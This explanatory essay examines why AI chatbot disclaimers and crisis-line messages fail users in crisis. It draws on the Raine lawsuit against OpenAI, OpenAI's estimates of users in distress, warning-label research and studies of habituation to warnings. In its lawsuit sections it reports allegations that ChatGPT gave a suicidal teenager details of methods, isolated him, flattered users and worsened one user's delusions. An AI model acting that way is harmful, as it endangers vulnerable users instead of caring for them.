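# When AI disclaimers fail: safeguards for users who cannot act on warnings

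## Disclaimers, reminders and hotline messages in AI products

Companies that make AI chatbots protect users partly through messages. A line near the text box warns that the chatbot makes mistakes, an answer about chest pain ends with advice to see a doctor, and a user who mentions suicide may get the number of a crisis line. These messages are informational safeguards, which leave the product unchanged and rely on the user to act. Behavioural safeguards, such as refusing a dangerous request or alerting a parent, change what the product does, what the user can easily do, or who else becomes involved. Informational safeguards cost companies little and serve most people well enough. They are weakest for users who are in no state to follow them, and a group of families is now raising that weakness in a Californian court.

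### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student in California, died by suicide in April 2025. On 26 August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Their *Complaint* (2025) contains seven claims. Four allege either a failure to warn, which concerns missing information, or a design defect, which concerns how the product worked. The parents plead each of these once as negligence and once under strict product liability, which requires no proof of carelessness. The other three claims are unfair competition, wrongful death and a survival action, which lets a family pursue claims that the dead person would have had.

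According to the Raines' *First Amended Complaint*, Adam began using ChatGPT for help with schoolwork in September 2024. That December, according to allegations reported by Fortune (2025), he told the chatbot that he was thinking about suicide and asked about methods, and it gave him details. It sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not. Adam mentioned suicide 213 times in the conversations and ChatGPT 1,275 times, while OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages as self-harm content. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reports that the parents also accuse the chatbot of drawing their son away from the people who supported him. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* quotes their description of his death as "the predictable result of deliberate design choices".

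OpenAI filed its answer to the lawsuit on 25 November 2025, calling the death a tragedy and denying that ChatGPT had caused it. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it of recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it. In the filing, OpenAI also blamed misuse and unforeseeable use of the product, according to LexisNexis, which cites NBC's reporting. In a public statement, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the parents had quoted selected portions of the chats, and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, disputes the company's account. The Decoder reports that he and the family accuse OpenAI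 of releasing GPT-4o despite concerns about its safety and its tendency to flatter.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A chatbot can name a hotline in one reply and discuss methods a few replies later, and OpenAI has described this pattern. In a blog post that Daily Journal quoted in August 2025, the company wrote that ChatGPT might correctly point to a hotline when someone first mentions intent, but after many messages give an answer that breaches its safeguards. (By October it was reporting over 95% reliability for its latest models on a set of difficult long conversations.) "More than 100 times" is a count of messages sent, and it doesn't show where in the conversations they came, what else the same replies contained, or whether a boy in Adam's condition could have acted on them. The count also doesn't settle causation in either direction, since suicide seldom has a single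 cause.

The case has not reached a verdict. On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy combined it with eleven others as San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), although Matthew Raine opposed this, and stayed all twelve until a trial judge took over. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that by August the trial judge, Ethan Schulman, was approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers. On 1 December 2026 KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) still described liability as an open question. By then the proceeding had grown to 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Much now depends on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is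 a service, in which case product liability law would not apply and the families would have to prove negligence.

### Five common messages

Most protective messages in AI products are one of five types, which differ a good deal in how much they leave the user to do.

- The error notice is usually a standing line near the text box, to the effect that the system can make mistakes. The user has to doubt an answer that reads fluently, find another source and compare the two.
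- "Not medical advice", along with its legal and financial versions, disclaims professional standing. The user has to treat the answer as general information and take the decision to a professional, which assumes that they can reach and afford one.
- The not-human reminder states that the chatbot is an AI and not a person. It calls for no outward act. The user has to correct a belief, or more often a feeling, about what is on the other end, and rely on it less.
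- The break reminder appears during a long session and suggests stopping for a while. The user has to interrupt something absorbing, typically when carrying on takes a single tap.
- The crisis referral names a hotline, emergency service or professional. The user has to leave the conversation, contact a stranger and explain what is wrong.

Crisis referrals are the hardest of these messages to act on, and companies send them to the users in the worst condition. Error notices go to everyone, and acting on one takes a few minutes of checking.

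A single reply can combine informational and behavioural safeguards. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) includes a sample exchange in which a frightened user writes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model replies that no aircraft can do so, offers exercises for calming panic, suggests talking to a friend or a doctor, and mentions that people in the United States can text 988, the national crisis line. The suggestion to text 988 is informational, because it has no effect unless the user acts on it. The refusal to go along with the delusion is behavioural, because OpenAI trained the model to respond differently and the user benefits without having to do anything. Similarly, a break reminder that the user can dismiss is informational, while a chatbot that stops for ten minutes imposes friction, a deliberate delay or extra step.

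OpenAI already uses several behavioural safeguards. It routes some sensitive conversations to models it considers safer, and it notifies parents of safety concerns if they have linked their account to their teenager's. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact, whom OpenAI would notify if the user seemed to need support. OpenAI has since tested "safety summaries" to help recognise risks that become clear only over many messages.

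### How many users are affected

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of the percentage of ChatGPT users who show signs of serious distress in a given week. Its February 2026 update reported more than 900 million weekly users but gave no new percentages. The table applies the October percentages to the 800 million weekly users that TechBriefly (2025) reported alongside the estimates, and to the February total. The February calculation assumes that the percentages did not change over the winter.

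| Signs in the user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week, at 800 million users | People per week, at 900 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |
| Possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 630,000 |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |

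The figures are even smaller as a share of messages, at 0.05% for suicidal thoughts or intent (a broader category that includes implicit signs), 0.01% for psychosis or mania, and 0.03% for emotional attachment.

To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each kind of conversation looks like, had outside clinicians review its definitions, and used a detection system to find matching conversations in real traffic. Such conversations are rare, and a detector for rare events makes many false alarms. As a hypothetical example, if 1,000 users in every million are at risk, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging one in a thousand of everyone else, it will flag 900 people correctly and 999 wrongly. The apparent rate would be 0.19%, nearly double the true rate of 0.10%. A detector can also miss people who write about suicide in veiled terms. OpenAI acknowledges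 the trade-off and says it has to tolerate some false positives, but its post gives no error rates, so outsiders cannot correct the estimates.

The figures have other limits. The three groups overlap, so adding up the rows would count some people twice. A weekly figure also understates the number of people affected over a year if different people are in distress in different weeks. OpenAI has no category for intoxication and gives no separate figure for children, and the data cover only one company's chatbot. Emotional attachment is also not an emergency in the way suicidal planning is.

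Even if nine in ten of the suicide flags were wrong, the first row would still represent more than 100,000 people a week.

### Users who cannot act and users who do not want to

The people in the first two rows may be in an acute crisis, a short period of high risk that can impair judgement or self-control. Severe intoxication also counts as an acute crisis. A message can fail differently in each state. Someone intent on suicide may read the hotline number but be unable to imagine that calling would help. A person in psychosis, who has lost touch with reality, may take a reminder that the AI is not human for a coded signal. People in mania, a state of abnormally raised mood and energy, are often convinced that nothing is wrong, so a message for people in trouble seems meant for someone else. A very drunk user may decide to call and then forget. Clinicians would ask about decision-making capacity,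 the ability to understand, appreciate, reason about and express a choice. They judge it for a specific decision at a specific time.

Some newer lawsuits concern psychosis and bipolar disorder. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents plaintiffs, says that two of its clients developed psychosis over several months of using ChatGPT. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that the chatbot worsened his delusions. These are allegations, but they describe users for whom a small-print disclaimer would have been a poor safeguard.

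Some children cannot act on a message even when they are calm. A young child may not grasp what it means for a machine to be wrong, and a teenager may need an adult to book an appointment or pay for it. But warnings can still be useful to young users. The newest death in the San Francisco proceeding is that of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, whose father told The San Francisco Focal that his son would not have touched ChatGPT had he known of a risk. If that is right, a warning might have worked at the outset, when Mathias was using the chatbot for schoolwork and photo captions. The same lawsuit alleges that after he asked whether he should kill himself, ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. Those allegations concern missing behavioural safeguards at a later stage, when information would have been much less likely to help.

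External circumstances can also prevent a user from acting on a warning. The 988 line serves the United States, so a user in Beirut who reads the number and wants to call cannot reach anyone through it.

Some users can act on a warning but don't want to. Many people understand a referral and turn it down, for reasons that may include shame, cost or fear of the police arriving at the door. Others are content as they are. In another of OpenAI's sample exchanges, the user says they like talking to AIs more than to real people, and nothing suggests that they are unable to phone a friend.

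Users who cannot act on a warning need different remedies from users who do not want to. A clearer or louder message is nearly useless to someone who cannot act. The product has to do more itself, another person has to step in, or something has to hold off the danger until the crisis passes. For someone who does not want to act, it makes sense to offer help in a form they might accept, such as a text line instead of a phone call, and beyond a certain point to respect the refusal. A company that mistakes inability for reluctance will keep repeating a message the user cannot follow. The opposite mistake may lead it to contact a competent adult's family against that adult's wishes.

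Many users will be able to act on a warning at some times and not at others. A suicidal person may be unreachable at midnight but willing to talk an hour later. The plaintiffs' lawyers argued in their memorandum to San Francisco Superior Court that ChatGPT fails to use the moments when a user voices ambivalence or insight. A safeguard that relies on the user to act has to be visible at such a moment and easy enough to use before it passes.

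Three questions follow: when information is enough, what should replace it when it is not, and how to test either kind of safeguard. Information is enough for much everyday use, such as a calm adult checking a recipe or a date. Some legislatures have gone further and made certain reminders compulsory. Replacing information with another safeguard creates other problems. If half of the 1.2 million weekly suicide flags were false, a system that automatically alerted a relative each time would send 600,000 mistaken alerts a week, and many would disclose things the user had said in confidence.

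The available figures on these safeguards mostly describe what the chatbot wrote, not how many people went on to get help. OpenAI reports that its October 2025 update led to 65 to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its own standards, and it told the court that ChatGPT had urged Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times.

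## How a warning changes behaviour, stage by stage

A warning on a screen can fail at any of several steps before a person gets help. Researchers have spent decades studying where product labels and safety signs fail. Most of their evidence concerns cigarettes, alcohol, chemicals and machinery, but the steps are much the same for a disclaimer under a chatbot's answer.

### The stages

Michael Wogalter, a psychologist at North Carolina State University, and his colleagues set out these steps in the Communication-Human Information Processing model, or C-HIP. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) describes a warning passing from a source, such as a manufacturer, through a channel, such as a label or a recorded voice, to a receiver. The receiver then has to notice the warning, understand it, believe it, feel motivated to comply,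 and act.

Five workers use an industrial cleaner labelled with a warning to wear gloves. The first doesn't notice the label because the print is small. The second sees it but cannot read the language. The third has used the cleaner bare-handed for years and doesn't believe it is harmful. The fourth believes the label but is in a hurry, and the fifth goes to fetch gloves and finds the box empty. All five get the cleaner on their hands. Larger print would help only the first, and the fifth needs the gloves to be restocked.

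*Preface to the Special Issue* (Mayhorn and Wogalter, 2010) summarises a later version of the model, which divides the first stage into catching a person's attention and holding it. It adds memory to the comprehension stage, because people often need to remember a warning some time after reading it. It also gives more weight to surroundings, such as poor lighting or the presence of other people. People also stop noticing a warning they have encountered many times (habituation).

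### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a chatbot shows a crisis referral to 1,000 users and 60% of them notice it. Of those who notice, 80% understand it. Of those who understand, 70% believe that it applies to them and that the hotline could help. Of those who believe it, 60% feel motivated to call, and half of the motivated users do call. The share who comply is then:

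0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 ≈ 0.10

At least half of the users get through each stage, yet nine in ten never call. The company makes the message larger and brighter, so that 90% notice it, and compliance rises to 15%. But if the users are in acute crisis and only 20% get through each of the last two stages, compliance drops to 2%, even with the larger message.

| Users remaining, out of 1,000 | Original message | More visible message | More visible message, users in acute crisis |
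|---|---|---|---|
| Notice it | 600 | 900 | 900 |
| Understand it | 480 | 720 | 720 |
| Believe it | 336 | 504 | 504 |
| Feel motivated to call | 202 | 302 | 101 |
| Call | 101 | 151 | 20 |

Even if every user in crisis noticed, understood and believed the message, only 4% would comply, because the rates at the last two stages are each 0.2 (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). The original, less visible message would have produced 13 calls, seven fewer than the redesigned one. Doubling each of the last two rates would raise the number of calls from 20 to 81.

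An average across all users can hide the problem. If 10 users in every 1,000 are in crisis and the other 990 respond as in the middle column, overall compliance is still 15%. A company that looked only at that figure would conclude that the redesign had worked.

The rates can be multiplied because each one is conditional on the stage before it. The figure of 0.7, for example, is the share who believe the message among those who have understood it. A researcher who measured belief across all 1,000 users could not use that number in this calculation. The example assumes that the later rates stay the same when more people notice the message, which is doubtful. People who notice a message only when it is very loud may care less about its content. Wogalter and colleagues also warn that sound alerts annoy people, particularly when false alarms are common.

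### Pooled evidence on consumer labels

Mostafa Purmehdi and three co-authors tried to measure how much warning labels achieve at each stage. Their meta-analysis pooled 243 results from 66 papers, with about 33,000 participants in all, and was more than three times the size of its largest predecessor. They expressed each result as a correlation, where 0 means the warning made no difference and 1 means a perfect relationship. The work appeared in a journal as *The effectiveness of warning labels for consumers* (2017), and Purmehdi's *Two Essays on Customer Protection Initiatives* (2016) gives the full account.

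The results depended on the type of advice on the label. Some labels carry advice on using a product safely, such as wearing gloves. Others, mainly on cigarettes and alcohol, carry advice to cut down or stop.

| What the researchers measured | Labels asking for safe use | Labels asking people to cut down or stop |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Comprehension | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Recall | 0.32 | 0.31 |
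| Judgement | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Behaviour | 0.39 | 0.18 |

The two kinds of label did about equally well until the last row, where safe-use labels accounted for roughly 15% of the variation in behaviour and the other labels for about 3% (the squares of 0.39 and 0.18). Purmehdi offers several explanations. The harm from a chemical splash is immediate and easy to believe in, while cancer is distant and uncertain. Wearing gloves also lets a worker carry on with the job, whereas a smoker who obeys the label gives up something they want and may also feel judged.

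These correlations cannot be multiplied together as if each were the share of people who pass from one stage to the next. They come from different studies of different people, and for safe-use labels behaviour responded more than judgement did, which a simple chain of losses would not predict. The "behaviour" row covers more than actions, because the team also counted intentions to buy or quit and ratings of how well a label would persuade other people. The effect on behaviour in any one study could plausibly range from −0.30, meaning the label backfired, to 0.88. The team left out studies of patients and people with addictions, so the averages describe ordinary consumers, the people most able to act on a label.

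### Attention, intention and behaviour in smokers

Cigarette warnings are useful for separating the stages because researchers have tested them on real packs. For a long time, though, researchers even in this field mostly measured what smokers thought. *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings* (Noar, Hall and colleagues, 2016) pooled experiments that compared picture warnings with text, and pictures did better on 20 of 25 outcomes. Only one of the experiments, with 56 smokers, examined smoking itself, and it found no change.

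*Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior* (Brewer, Hall and colleagues, 2016) reports a later and much larger randomised trial, with 2,149 adult smokers in California and North Carolina. Each week for four weeks, the smokers brought in their own cigarettes and staff stuck labels on the packs. Half got one of the existing text warnings on the side of the pack. The other half got a text warning with a picture of a health harm, covering the top half of the front and back.

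The pictures held attention better. On a five-point scale of how much they thought about the warning, smokers averaged 3.0 with pictures and 2.3 with text. Intentions to quit were only slightly stronger with pictures, at 2.7 against 2.5 on a four-point scale. In the picture group, 40% reported trying to quit for at least a day, against 34% of the text group, or about one more smoker in every 17. At the end of the trial, 5.7% of the picture group and 3.8% of the text group had not smoked for a week.

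The pictures did not change belief, as both groups rated the likelihood of harm from smoking at 3.4 out of 5. The smokers already knew that cigarettes were dangerous, and the pictures seem to have worked by upsetting them, keeping the subject on their minds and starting conversations. People can evidently reach the last stage without changing their minds at the third, so C-HIP is better read as a list of places where a warning may fail than as a fixed sequence.

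The trial relied on smokers' reports of their own behaviour, and they may have guessed what the researchers hoped for. They may also have been unusually keen to quit, since about a quarter had tried in the month before the trial. The picture labels were also larger and sat on the front, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the picture from that of size and position.

For *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers' Cognitions*, Strong, Pierce and colleagues (2021) recruited 357 daily smokers in San Diego who were not ready to quit, and sold them cigarettes for three months in their usual packs, in blank packs or in packs with graphic warnings. The graphic packs made cigarettes less enjoyable and led smokers to think more often about quitting, but produced no measurable change in smoking. At three months, smokers in every group had cut down by about two cigarettes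 a day, and saliva tests for cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine, showed no difference between the groups. In the graphic group 5.5% had quit for a month, against 4.7% of those with ordinary packs. The whole trial had only 16 quitters, so it could have missed a modest effect.

The two trials suggest that a warning can prompt people who are already close to acting but has much less effect on others. A study of sugary drinks suggests that habit is another obstacle. Ding, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *How does habit strength affect reactions to warning labels?*, asked 1,200 Chinese consumers to choose between drinks online, with or without a health warning on the sugary ones. The warning reduced choices of sugary drinks overall, but when the sample was split by habit, the effect was significant only among people who drank them one to six times a week. It had no measurable effect on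 those who drank them every day, though there were only 101 of them, and the choices were hypothetical.

### Alcohol labels in and out of the laboratory

In *The effectiveness of alcohol label information for increasing knowledge and awareness* (2023), Edmunds, Gold and colleagues reviewed experiments published up to 2018. They concluded that alcohol labels can improve awareness of health risks but are unlikely to change behaviour.

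*Nature and Potential Impact of Alcohol Health Warning Labels* (Kokole, Anderson and Jané-Llopis, 2021) reviews newer work, including a more encouraging case from Canada. Researchers there put bright, specific labels, including a cancer warning, on most of the alcohol in the participating liquor stores of one area. People remembered the labels, and alcohol sales fell compared with a control area. The labels also gave advice on low-risk drinking, so the cancer warning may not have caused the whole effect. The review found no other long-term trial in real shops.

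The review also describes an online experiment in which people who saw labels with pictures chose alcoholic drinks less often than people who saw text alone. When researchers repeated the comparison with regular drinkers in a laboratory laid out like a shop, none of the labels affected what they bought.

### Warnings that do nothing, or do harm

Trigger warnings tell people that upsetting material is coming, so that they can prepare for it or avoid it. Bridgland, Jones and Bellet (2023) pooled the experiments in *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* and found that people who had received a warning were just as distressed by the material as people who had not, and more anxious while waiting for it. In most studies the warnings did not lead people to avoid the material, and in some circumstances they made people more likely to look. The researchers suggest this is a "forbidden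 fruit" effect, according to Medical Xpress (2023).

The evidence is limited to 12 reports by Life in Mind's count, and The Mental Elf, a research blog, notes that the studies define and measure warnings in ways that are hard to compare. Still, the null result is consistent with the stages. People notice and understand trigger warnings, but the warnings seldom include instructions on how to prepare. Bridgland suggests teaching people ways to manage their emotions, so that they have something to do when a warning appears.

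Sensitivity screens add a little friction. Instagram, for instance, blurs a disturbing image and shows a notice over it, and the user has to tap to uncover it. In experiments, Bridgland and other psychologists found that most people uncovered the image. People with more symptoms of mental illness, the people the screens might be expected to protect, were no more likely to leave it covered. Related experiments found that more people left the image covered when the screen described it, which fits the idea that a vague notice arouses curiosity.

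The most serious dispute over whether a warning caused harm concerns antidepressants. In 2004 the US Food and Drug Administration ordered a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, about suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children and adolescents taking the drugs. It acted because pooled trials had shown that both were more common among young patients on antidepressants than among those on a placebo. In 2007 it extended the warning to young adults. The agency wanted doctors and families to watch patients closely, especially early in treatment, but did not tell them to avoid the drugs.

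In 2014, researchers using records from a group of US health plans reported that after the warnings and the press coverage, antidepressant use among young people had fallen and suicidal behaviour had risen. They did not find a rise in deaths by suicide. Because the records were unreliable on suicide attempts, the researchers used a related diagnosis as a proxy. Critics replied that this diagnosis missed many attempts and included many events that were not attempts, and that more direct measures showed no such increase. They also doubted that anyone could attribute a population-wide change to one warning.

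The fall in treatment is better supported than the rise in suicidal behaviour, and is worrying on its own. Doctors and families noticed the warning, believed it and acted on it, but some seem to have avoided the drug instead of monitoring the patient as the agency had asked. A test of a warning therefore has to check what people did in response, including things that nobody asked them to do.

### Features of warnings that people follow

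Successful warnings tend to be specific, timely and easy to obey. To make warnings specific, Wogalter and colleagues recommend naming the hazard, the consequence and the action to take. "Severe lung injury can result" is better than "You could be injured", and a label should name the type of mask to wear instead of just mentioning protective equipment. In the experiments they review, explicit warnings led people to see more danger and use protective equipment more often.

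A timely warning appears close to the hazard, in both time and place. In one experiment, 98% of participants noticed a warning on the filing cabinet they were working with. A pack-a-day smoker may likewise see the label on a cigarette pack around 600 times a month, usually just before lighting up.

Ease is probably the most important of the three for anyone in difficulty. The best evidence is the difference between safe-use labels and labels meant to get people to stop. Brewer and colleagues removed a quitting helpline number from their pictures because the tobacco industry had challenged it in court, and they suspect that the warnings would have worked better with it. They argue that fear fades quickly, so a frightened smoker needs something to do at once.

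Social influence, such as having someone else in the room, also helps. In Purmehdi's analysis, it had a correlation of 0.33 with a label's effectiveness, compared with 0.22 for a more striking shape and 0.19 for bolder text. The figure for social influence is tentative because it is based on only five results. Eye-catching pictures that made no appeal to fear had almost no effect (0.03).

By these standards, a crisis referral is specific and timely, because it gives a number and can appear as soon as a user mentions suicide. But it is hard to act on, because it asks a distressed user to contact a stranger. Wogalter and colleagues advise training people in advance when a warning calls for an immediate or complicated response. Power plant operators, for example, learn what each alarm requires before it sounds, because they would struggle to work it out from the alarm alone.

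## Why repeated warnings stop being noticed

Someone who uses a chatbot every day may see the same disclaimer hundreds of times in a month, and nearly always nothing goes wrong. Under those conditions people stop noticing the disclaimer, however well it is worded. Computer security researchers have measured this effect, called habituation, closely because browsers and phones warn their users so often.

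### Habituation, fatigue and reasoned dismissal

People who move next to a railway line soon stop noticing the trains, although they hear as well as before. *Habituation to pain*, a review of pain research, quotes the standard 2009 definition, which counts a declining response as habituation only if tired senses or muscles do not explain it. Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2021), in *Context-Specific Habituation*, describe habituation as learning to ignore irrelevant stimuli, which make up most of what reaches the senses at any moment.

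*Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* and *Learning in Plants* both list regular patterns in this decline. The response falls steeply at first and then levels off, and it falls faster when the stimulus is weak or frequent. It partly recovers after a pause, but declines more quickly with each new round of repetition. A strong, unfamiliar stimulus can restore it. Habituation also spreads to similar stimuli.

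According to one theory, the brain stores a model of each stimulus and compares new stimuli with it. If they match, the brain holds back its response without the person being aware of it. A warning that looks different should get more attention because it does not match the stored model.

Fatigue and deliberate dismissal can look the same from outside. A tired person responds less to everything, including new signals. A person who has learned that an alarm is usually wrong may notice it every time and dismiss it on purpose. Rest helps the tired person, and a new design may help someone who is habituated to a warning, but an alarm that is usually wrong has to become more accurate.

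### Brain scans and a three-week field experiment

Attention to a repeated warning can begin to decline almost at once. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) reports a sharp drop in activity in the brain's visual areas after only the second exposure to a security warning. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings* (Zaaba, Lim Xin Yi and colleagues, 2021) describes another experiment, in which the time people spent on a repeated message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures.

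In a longer study, *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues from the same research group scanned the brains of 15 young adults and tracked their eye movements on five consecutive days. Each day, participants saw 20 warnings four times in the same form and another 20 once in each of four versions, which added a symbol, a red background, a jiggling animation or a zoom. Each image stayed up for three seconds. On average, participants' eyes rested on 9.1 points of a warning on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth.

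A night without warnings restored only some of the lost attention, and by the fifth day the scans showed no significant overnight recovery. Attention to the changing warnings fell more slowly. Still, the participants were lying in a scanner looking at 260 images a day, and they only had to rate how severe each warning was.

The researchers therefore ran a second experiment in ordinary life. They built an Android app store, told students it belonged to someone else, and asked them to install and rank three apps a day for 15 weekdays. Before each installation, the store showed a warning that listed the permissions the app requested. Four permissions were dangerous, such as deleting the user's photos, and the students had passed a quiz on which ones to refuse. The 102 students in the analysis saw nearly five warnings a weekday, and about a third of the warnings included a dangerous permission.

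At the start, students refused 87% of the dangerous apps. After three weeks, those who saw a fixed warning refused 55%, while those whose warning kept changing refused 76%. The study's statistical model gives the rate of decline in odds, meaning refusals divided by installations. Each fixed warning lowered the log of the odds by 0.027, and each changing one by 0.012. The number of warnings that it takes to halve the odds is then:

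ln 2 ÷ 0.027 ≈ 26 for the fixed design, and ln 2 ÷ 0.012 ≈ 58 for the changing one

At the students' pace, 26 warnings took between five and six weekdays. A break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds of a refusal, although that estimate is imprecise.

The students still knew which permissions were dangerous. When the experiment ended, they rated their concern about the dangerous permissions at 6.0 out of 7, compared with 2.0 for the harmless ones. They seem to have stopped checking the list.

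Habituation may not explain the whole decline. None of the apps did any harm, so students may also have concluded that the warnings were false alarms. Vance and colleagues point out that the apps were just as harmless for the students who saw changing warnings, and those students kept refusing at a much higher rate. That is good evidence that the warnings' appearance mattered, but concluding that they were false alarms could still explain some of the decline in both groups.

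Changing the warning helped for the full three weeks of the experiment. It took 16 designs, with a new set of four every four days, and refusals still fell by 11 percentage points. A company that varied a warning this way would only slow habituation, and might eventually run out of designs that felt new.

### How habituation spreads to new warnings

People can ignore a warning they have never seen before because it looks like something they see all the time. *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) tested this on 600 American online workers, who sorted pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons. After each picture, a small box showed their score, and they had to click to close it. A realistic browser security warning appeared in place of the first score box for half the participants, and after 14 score boxes for the rest.

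Two of the warnings looked much like the score box. Participants clicked through a request for their location about 25% of the time if it came first and 46% if it came after the boxes. For a warning about installing a browser extension, the figures were about 25% and 39%, and the difference was only just statistically significant. The click-through rate did not change significantly for two security messages that looked quite different from the score box.

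To rule out fatigue, the researchers showed some participants a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning. People closed it about as quickly after 14 boxes as at the start, so they had not sped up at everything. Vance and colleagues acknowledge that people may also have become absorbed in the task or learned where to click.

*The Fog of Warnings* (2025), a later paper with the same main title, reports two field experiments and a brain-imaging study. It concludes that the habit of ignoring routine notifications can spread to warnings even when people can consciously tell the two apart. The effect was weaker when warnings looked different from notifications or required a different response. This conflicts with the common software design rule that every message in a product should look alike.

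### Browser warnings that most people heed

Some warnings remain useful despite habituation. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reports how people responded to more than 25 million real warnings in Firefox and Chrome. The table gives the share of warnings that people clicked past to reach the site. Malware is harmful software, phishing sites imitate real ones to steal passwords, and a connection warning means the browser cannot confirm that the connection to a site is private.

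| Type of warning | Clicked past in Firefox | Clicked past in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Connection not verified | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People heeded most of the warnings in five of the six categories. These users had agreed to share data with the browser's maker, and Akhawe and Felt suspect that such people are more likely than average to click past a warning.

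Accuracy probably explains part of the pattern. Nearly all the malware and phishing warnings were correct, while harmless but badly configured websites triggered many of the connection warnings. People therefore had good reason to take malware and phishing warnings more seriously.

Repetition may explain part of the gap between the browsers in how often users clicked past warnings. Firefox by default remembered a user's decision to trust a site, whereas Chrome repeated the connection warning at every visit. Suppose someone turns back from one suspect site and visits another nine times. They would click past one of two warnings (50%) in Firefox but nine of ten (90%) in Chrome, despite making the same choices. Chrome users also saw more warnings, which may have taught them to pay less attention. They clicked past the most common type of connection error fastest and most often, as habituation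 would predict, though they may also have learned to expect that error on certain sites.

Google later redesigned Chrome's connection warning, as described in *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015). The redesign cut the text to plain language, made the button for turning back bright blue, and moved the option to continue behind a link marked "Advanced". After the release, the share of warnings that users heeded rose from 37% to 62%. Surveys found that people still understood the warning poorly, so the layout had changed their behavior without teaching them much about the danger.

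Malkin and Egelman (2018), in *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*, asked over 6,000 users about real warnings soon after they appeared. Users gave many reasons for obeying or ignoring the warnings, and the study found no dominant cause of failure, such as habituation. However, a survey may miss habituation, because people are largely unaware of it.

Unlike most AI disclaimers, a browser warning fills the page and stops the site from loading, so a person who does nothing stays safe. A chatbot user who does nothing about a disclaimer carries on reading. Browser warnings therefore succeed partly because they block the site by default, which is a behavioural safeguard.

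### Drug-safety alerts in hospitals

Hospital prescribing systems warn doctors about allergies, excessive doses and drugs that interact badly. Doctors dismiss most of these alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found average override rates between 46% and 96%. When experts checked the overrides, they judged between 29% and 100% of them appropriate, depending on the study.

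A high override rate may reflect good judgement about bad alerts. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 alerts from the most severe category at a large teaching hospital. Doctors overrode 88% of them. Pharmacists recommended a change in only 3.2% of the overridden cases they reviewed. One combination of two types of blood thinner produced about half of the alerts. The system also searched too wide a period for possible interactions and did not use facts about the individual patient, such as heart test results.

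Researchers often describe the problem as alert fatigue. Ray and Wilson (2026) define this as dismissing alerts because they are excessive or irrelevant, and say the criteria for detecting it are poor. Their definition covers both habituation and reasoned dismissal. Two doctors may have the same override rate even if one no longer reads alerts and the other reads them all and rejects the bad ones. The first may miss a vital alert that the second would probably catch.

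Hospitals have tried removing low-value alerts, narrowing the rules that trigger them and ranking the rest by severity. Doctors tend to accept a larger share of alerts after such changes, but some of that improvement may arise only because there are fewer useless alerts to dismiss. In a hypothetical hospital, a doctor receives 100 alerts, heeds eight of the ten that matter and dismisses the rest, for an override rate of 92%. If the hospital removes 70 of the useless alerts, the rate falls to 73% (22 of 30), although the doctor still heeds only eight of the ten that matter.

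Harm to patients is a better measure. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a large evidence review, found moderate-strength evidence that improved or better-targeted systems were associated with fewer medication errors and fewer injuries from drugs. Prescribing systems with drug alerts also reduced errors overall, despite the high override rates. Even a warning that people mostly dismiss can be worth having if it catches an occasional serious mistake and takes little effort to dismiss.

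### Disclaimers and hotline messages in chatbots

These experiments show that attention to warnings on computers and phones falls with repetition, partly recovers after a pause, and can also decline for similar messages. None of them involved a chatbot. It is reasonable to expect the same pattern with chatbot messages, because habituation is a general form of learning, but the rates could be quite different. To measure those rates, researchers would have to follow the same users through many exposures, as the app-store experiment did, rather than show each person a disclaimer once.

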